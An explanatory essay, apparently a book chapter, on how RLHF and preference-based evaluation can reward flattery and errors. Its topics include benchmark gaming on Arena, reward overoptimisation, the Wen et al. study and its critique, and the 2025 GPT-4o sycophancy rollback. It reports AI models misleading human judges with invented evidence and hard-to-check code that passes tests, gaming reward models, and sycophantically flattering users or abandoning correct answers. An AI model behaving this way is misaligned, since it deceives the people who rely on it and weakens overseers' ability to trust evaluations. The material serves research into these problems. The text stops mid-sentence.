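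Arena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Meta answered that it experimented with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised ones. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test questions. Meta would not have needed to, because with 27 private versions and quick public votes it could have arrived at long, cheerful answers by trial and error.

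### Checking the LLM judge

Developers check an LLM judge by comparing its choices with people's. Agreement can be far higher when the judge ranks whole models than when it picks between two answers. On single comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's contractors 58.6 per cent of the time, not far above chance, though InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. For whole models, Singh and colleagues report a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard's results and Arena's human rankings.

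Both figures can be accurate, because random mistakes average out. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 60 per cent of the time, and an LLM judge matches each human choice 58.6 per cent of the time, with its mistakes falling at random. The judge will then prefer A in

0.60 × 0.586 + 0.40 × 0.414 = 51.7 per cent

of comparisons. It picks the right winner but shrinks the lead from 10 points to 1.7. People could show that A was ahead in about 100 comparisons, while the LLM judge would need about 3,250. At Maverick's prices those 3,250 judgements cost $1.30, against at least $29 for the human ones, so a poor judge can still be the cheaper way to find the better model.

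Bias does not average out as comparisons are added. The wording of Rafailov and colleagues' instructions changed whether GPT-4 favoured DPO or PPO, and more comparisons could not have shown which wording was right. GPT-4 also tends to favour models trained on its own output, so a developer who uses it both to write training data and to judge the resulting model may be measuring how closely that model resembles GPT-4.

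A second judge helps only if its biases differ from the first's. Mahadik and colleagues' two judges closely agreed in how they ranked DPO settings, which shows that the rankings were repeatable. People might still have ranked the settings differently, since both judges may have learned similar biases from similar data.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A fault in the judge does more damage once training optimises against that judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. They called this the gold model and treated its score as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on most of those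 labels, and then optimised against the smaller models while recording scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

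best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull the result down. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a ÷ 2b. Taking a as 1 and b as 0.25, purely for illustration, gives this curve:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True reward |
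|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better than choosing the best of six. The extra search mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

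Larger reward models and more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. Strengthening the KL penalty (a higher τ) had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the true reward available at a given divergence. This last result may depend on the experimental settings.

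DPO over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Small models, and models that training held close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. When longer answers no longer raise a model's score, training may instead favour another feature that the judge overrates.

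Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that training allows, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The argument treats training as a search for the best of many answers whose quality varies at random. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the data can't support a gain larger than about √(2 ln 2M). For a similar reason, a divergence of K from the starting model allows a gain of at most √(2K). The divergence should therefore grow only as fast as ln M, since a larger one risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

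The rule was tested without human judges, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence that the curve flattens is stronger than the evidence for its exact formula. If the rule carried over to Llama 2, doubling Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have raised the limit on improvement by only 2 or 3 per cent.

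Win rates are cheap to measure, so developers can compare several stages of training and keep the one before over-optimisation makes the model worse. This works only if the judge notices the decline. Gao and colleagues could see it because their gold model was separate from the model they optimised against and was correct by definition. Developers often have neither advantage, because the people who judge the finished model tend to have the same weaknesses as the people who supplied its training data.

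### Judges who approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

The first task used questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes. For the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote short programs. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, people earned more for correct judgements.

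The team trained two versions of the question-answering model with PPO. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgements on this task, and the other used a general reward model trained on Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

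| | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance. After RLHF, more judges rated wrong answers to the reading questions as certainly correct, and more rated wrong programs as probably correct.

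The judges worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for the wrong choice, and the coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong. All three models had still improved by the measure that developers usually rely on.

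Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this. They reran the code for the reading task and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the training examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Neither model could identify the correct answer, so training could only reward an argument for sounding good. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

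They then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original training it had stayed at about 50 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. The original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so it also depended on the older model or on some other detail of the set-up.

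*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending the design. They wrote that many developers cut long texts to save computing. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real people can't check a long source for every answer they judge. Their paper described the training as standard practice but mentioned neither choice.

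The critics' evidence is also partial, because they tested one of the three cases, by computer only, and did not repeat the human study. On programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues' own comparison agrees with the critique on one point. Models rewarded directly for correct answers became more accurate and misled people far less often.

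The experiment is therefore good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when a model has trained on a reward that can't detect them, but poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training, where developers can give the reward model the source text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback.

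Better checking was possible in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but expensive. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. If each person spent 15 minutes on the passage, one question would take 45 to 75 minutes of work. At $30 an hour, 384 questions would cost between $8,600 and $14,400, roughly ten times as much as using the three-minute judges. A developer can measure clarity, tone and layout to within 5 points in an afternoon, because judges notice them immediately. Mistakes that only a careful reader would find cost far more to measure, and a quick test can count them as improvements.

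## Why does training on approval produce flattery?

The judges in Wen and colleagues' study approved wrong answers because they could not find the mistakes in the time they had. People can also approve a poor answer because it agrees with them. A model trained on such approval may learn to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or sound judgement.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not in itself a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning endorsement of a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. This makes sycophancy harder to measure, because someone must first decide whether the user was right.

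### Kinds of sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for several kinds of flattery in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One was biased feedback. The assistants praised the same poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it.

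The assistants also abandoned correct answers when users mildly challenged them. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user doubted this and asked whether it was sure, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions after the same challenge. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also repeated users' errors. Asked to analyse a John Donne poem that the user had credited to Sylvia Plath, an assistant would discuss it as Plath's, even though it could name Donne when asked directly.

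These cases all involve a claim that someone can look up. Social sycophancy, a term from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. It can even take the form of disagreement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

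A warm reply can still correct the user. Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from endorsement by writing replies that either endorsed or criticised what a person had done, each in a friendly, human style and in a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement changed what readers thought about their own conduct, but the friendly tone made no significant difference. Training may still link warmth and endorsement. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compared models trained to be warm with the originals by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong belief. Only the extra errors in the second version counted as sycophancy, so ignorance alone did not raise a model's score.

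### What the preference data rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also made the first careful test of whether human preferences could be the cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used those features to predict which answer the human had chosen. It was right on 71.3 per cent of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

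With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently gave one of the largest increases, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the exercise on three public datasets and also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, which Sharma and colleagues had not done. An LLM judge graded both the claims and the answers, and it matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time in a check on 398 examples. The table gives the shares of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and less agreeable than the rejected one. The last column gives the difference between those shares for users' invalid claims about morals or personal relationships.

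| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59 per cent of cases in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared where the user had a valid point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that people generally prefer flattery. The Arena figure for invalid moral and personal claims is a large exception. Arena voters ask their own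 questions, so the person judging a flattering answer is often the one being flattered.

A reward model may still learn to favor agreement, even from harmless examples. If most users in the data are right, the better responses usually agree with them, and the reward model can learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human choices about helpfulness and AI choices about harmlessness. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote one reply that agreed convincingly with the mistake, one that only corrected it, and one that corrected it and explained why. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher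 45 per cent of the time.

The agreeing replies had an advantage, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. That is a severe test, although optimising hard against a reward model puts it under similar strain. Five crowd workers judged each pair, without internet access. Like the reward model, they tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

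### How a small tilt grows

A preference of 59 to 41 looks too weak to produce a flatterer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes it strong enough. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Under the exponential solution for RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward ÷ τ). Adding up the answers in each group gives

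odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(reward ÷ τ) over agreeing answers) ÷ (the same average over correcting answers)

When τ is high and optimisation is weak, the result depends only on mean rewards. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user get more reward on average than answers that correct them, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model would give it.

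The difference in reward comes from the raters. Suppose they pick the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those odds of 1.5 to 1 teach the reward model a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose also that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, all correcting answers earn the same lower reward, and the starting model agrees with the false belief in 30 per cent of its answers. At τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 39 per cent. At τ = 0.2, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, which raises the share to 76 per cent.

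| Raters pick the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Model agrees, τ = 1 | Model agrees, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | −0.41 | 22% | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 35% | 59% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 76% |

The 56 per cent row matches the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. Even that bias roughly doubles the rate of agreement when optimisation is strong.

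The increase also depends on how often the model endorsed the false belief before this training. If it did so only 2 per cent of the time, the rate rises to 3 per cent at τ = 1 and to 13 per cent at τ = 0.2. Flattery therefore grows fastest on questions that the model already answered inconsistently.

Over-optimisation can produce flattery even when the reward model prefers corrections on average. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers earn a reward of 0, the remaining tenth are eloquent and earn 2, and every correcting answer earns 0.5. Correcting answers then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.2. At τ = 1, the model's rate of agreement stays at about 30 per cent. At τ = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it rises to 50 per cent because training greatly increases the share of eloquent agreeing answers.

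Firm rejections work the other way, so a few flagrant falsehoods that nearly everyone rejects can offset many cases where raters mildly favour agreement. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it 99 times in 100 in the tenth, the average log-odds come out slightly below zero. Gentle training would then reduce agreement, even though raters favoured it in most comparisons.

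Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the tilt arises because raters may find the agreeing answer kinder or may share the user's mistake. The second cause should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so they expect such data to produce more sycophantic models than data from independent raters. They did not test this. The large preference in Arena data for endorsing invalid moral and personal claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

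### The prompts where training helped

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistake to factual questions from public test sets. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user questioned a first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar across test sets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

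On the remaining 60 to 70 per cent of prompts, the reward favoured correction. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to both groups. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, so optimising against the same reward model made the model more honest on most prompts.

This can hide the problem from anyone who looks only at an average. Suppose 35 per cent of prompts have raters who lean 60 to 40 towards agreement, the rest lean 60 to 40 against it, and the model starts at 30 per cent on all of them. With the figures in the table above, the overall rate after training is 28 per cent at τ = 1 and 30 per cent at τ = 0.2. In the second case the average hasn't moved, but the model now reliably flatters on about a third of the questions and reliably corrects on the rest. Real prompts would not split so evenly. In Shapira and colleagues'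 comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version before PPO.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, neither of which exists. A model also wrote the 128 answers under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without them. The best-of-n result is stronger evidence, because the model wrote those answers without such instructions and the tilt still predicted the direction of change.

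### How much flattery was there already?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference training is not the main cause of flattery. The researchers studied three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from every training stage. At each stage they measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. The table shows how many percentage points the preference stage added to each score.

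| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Echoes the user's opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validates the user in personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four cases out of nine, lowered it in four and left one unchanged, for an average change of about a quarter of a point. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Between the base model and the end of imitation training, the sycophancy score for personal advice rose by 27 to 35 points in every model family. The base models abandoned correct answers most often. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 2, which was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. During that training, it gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes even more often.

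The largest late increase in Yang and colleagues' figures came from a stage that didn't use preference pairs. OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions rose by 11.7 points during its final training on verifiable rewards, which came after DPO.

Shapira and colleagues' mechanism would also give an average near zero if preferences leaned towards agreement on some prompts and away from it on others. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of such a lean inside the models. They identified the pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers and measured how strongly each training example produced it. In all three model families, the preferred answers produced it more strongly than the rejected ones. But the imitation data produced it about as strongly overall, and there were 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples.

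Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this finding. Much of the imitation data came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. A small model that learned to flatter by copying one of them would appear, in this analysis, to have learned it without human preferences. The preference data in all three families were also public, so the results provide little evidence about a company that optimises hard on private ratings from its own users.

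Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of flattery. They had an LLM judge turn appealing values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading rubrics, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the results. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised a value than when they played it down. The researchers had selected values likely to cause this problem, and values chosen at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a description of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

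### What people like and what they ask for

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models and then tested how people responded to it. Their main result, published in *Science*, was that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American interpreted this in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to take the user's side.

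The paper's figures show that the 49 means percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline, 48 on average. The models therefore endorsed the user in about 87 per cent of the answers that took a side, whereas a relative increase would give 58 per cent. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The human baseline there was zero by construction, so a relative increase could not be calculated. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, reaches the same conclusion from a press report of one Llama model at 94 per cent, 55 points above people.

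The three experiments had 2,405 American participants. About 1,600 imagined themselves in a quarrel that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Participants whose behaviour was endorsed felt more in the right and less willing to make amends than those who were criticised. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50 per cent after an endorsing one.

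Participants also rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return to it. In the live chats, the quality advantage was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Many described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as support. The preference is therefore for endorsement over criticism, a wider contrast than a developer would usually face.

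Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Hall and Hart (2026) in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and the middle option was a popular model with its normal settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

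Other evidence suggests that people dislike flattery, or at least want only so much of it. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer when a user's moral claim was invalid, and favoured it by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey whose respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies to support the view that systems feel less trustworthy when they rarely challenge a mistaken premise.

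The difference between these results can be explained by who was judging and when. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers, who mostly preferred explained corrections, were assessing somebody else's misconception. Cheng and colleagues' participants had just read a verdict on themselves when they assessed it. People may sincerely want an honest adviser and still give a higher rating to the reply that takes their side. A company that asks customers for a rating at the end of an answer collects judgments like those of Cheng and colleagues' participants.

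Most faults that slip past a quick check annoy the customer later. A program that passes two easy tests and then crashes, for example, brings complaints to the developer. Flattery pleases both the rater, who prefers the agreeable answer, and the user, who gives it a thumbs up and comes back, so all the easily collected signals improve. The harm comes later and often falls on someone else, as when a user never sends an apology they owe or follows a bad plan that nobody questioned. OpenAI ran into this problem with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

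### Corrections

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is

τ × ln(average of exp(reward ÷ τ) over agreeing answers ÷ the same average over correcting answers)

or zero if that comes out negative. In the worked example it equals 0.41, exactly the gap that the raters introduced, and the model goes on agreeing 30 per cent of the time at any τ. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this gives the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The rest of what training taught should therefore survive as far as possible.

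They tested the mechanism but not the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that a cruder penalty, which subtracts a signal for agreement, reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The exact penalty needs a detector that can identify false beliefs and recognise agreement even when a model expresses it through tone or selective emphasis. A model trained against a faulty detector can learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. The penalty also only stops training from adding sycophancy, so Yang and colleagues' evidence suggests that much would remain.

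A simpler remedy costs almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before the text that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, in which a user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave consistently less sycophantic answers than with the ordinary one, but it still fell well short of a perfect judge. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge choosing from 4,096 answers by a model told to flatter would have picked a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time, while Claude 2's ordinary reward model did so about 75 per cent of the time.

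Other proposals change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters, then checking and reweighting the pairs so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated in cases where users are wrong. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper without experiments, Quan Cheng proposes training on what people reject instead of what they prefer, arguing that a factual error is a definite fault while "better" mixes many qualities. That might work for facts, but it looks less promising for personal advice, where people may reject the honest answer. Shapira and colleagues see replacing human raters with LLM judges as one way to avoid raters' biases, but this runs into the problem that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with rubrics for empathy and support.

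None of these measures is expensive beside a $500,000 labelling contract, so lack of money does not explain why sycophancy persists. A developer who adopts one has to be willing to accept how users react. If ordinary users respond as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, they will rate the corrected model lower for quality and return to it less often, so the correction will look like a mistake in a quick comparison or a short A/B test.

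## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on its users' ratings?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that many complained, although the company's A/B tests had shown that users liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### A reward made from clicks

Since GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it. The changes in the April update involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of the data, among other things.

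One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

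An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and the click signal scores it 0.6 points above. The flattering answer scores 0.21 points lower overall if clicks have a tenth of the total weight, but 0.06 points higher if they have four-tenths. Under the RLHF formula with τ at 0.1, a model that initially flattered users 30 per cent of the time would do so 5 per cent of the time with the lower weight and 44 per cent with the higher one.

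A few days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed one change and retrained the model, so the company's view of how much the ratings were to blame is its own early judgement.

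OpenAI was already using users' choices to train GPT-4o before it added the thumbs signal in April. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, for a 2026 article that To Vima republished, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates. They also said that staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

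### The tests before launch

OpenAI tested the new version offline on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and staff experienced in model design talked to it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of customers in an A/B test, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers and how much they used it.

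The offline results were generally good and the A/B test was favourable, but the test partly counted the same clicks that the training had just rewarded. Ziegler and colleagues had called this practice perilous when the raters were hired labellers, and here the raters were customers.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have checked this, although its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users. It was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not included this work in its launch process. Managers chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the update. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call".

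### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account of that decision in a November 2025 New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the decision was controversial among staff at the time. The article reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

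Engineers built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

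OpenAI, by contrast, says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the three employees are right, managers overruled a concern that staff had raised, which is a more serious failing than missing it.

Choosing the winner was a form of optimisation, as it was when Meta chose among its private versions on Arena. Even if clicks aren't used in training, keeping the version people return to most favours whatever makes them return. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement had that effect.

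This also complicates one of OpenAI's proposed remedies, which was to put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction. Return rates seem to measure that better than clicks do, but HH did well on return rates too. Asking people some weeks later whether the advice was any good might be a better measure, but it would take longer and fewer people would answer.

### Four days for HH, four months for its predecessor

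OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal". OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

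By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users.

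One possible reason the public hated what the A/B testers had liked is that each tester saw only answers to their own questions, whereas people on social media saw ChatGPT flattering strangers, often in reply to questions meant to provoke flattery. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

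OpenAI described the restored version, a late-March update that employees called GG, as more balanced. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the March version was still sycophantic.

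GG stayed in place until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. In total, people could use HH for about four days and GG, its milder predecessor, for more than four months.

### What a model can learn about the people who rate it

HH's flattery was easy to notice because it affected so many people. A model that behaved badly with only a few users would be much harder to catch. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment that produced such a model by training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

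They started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations to train the first model with KTO, which learns from good-or-bad labels, and then collected new conversations with the result. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings for the conversations, in four settings:

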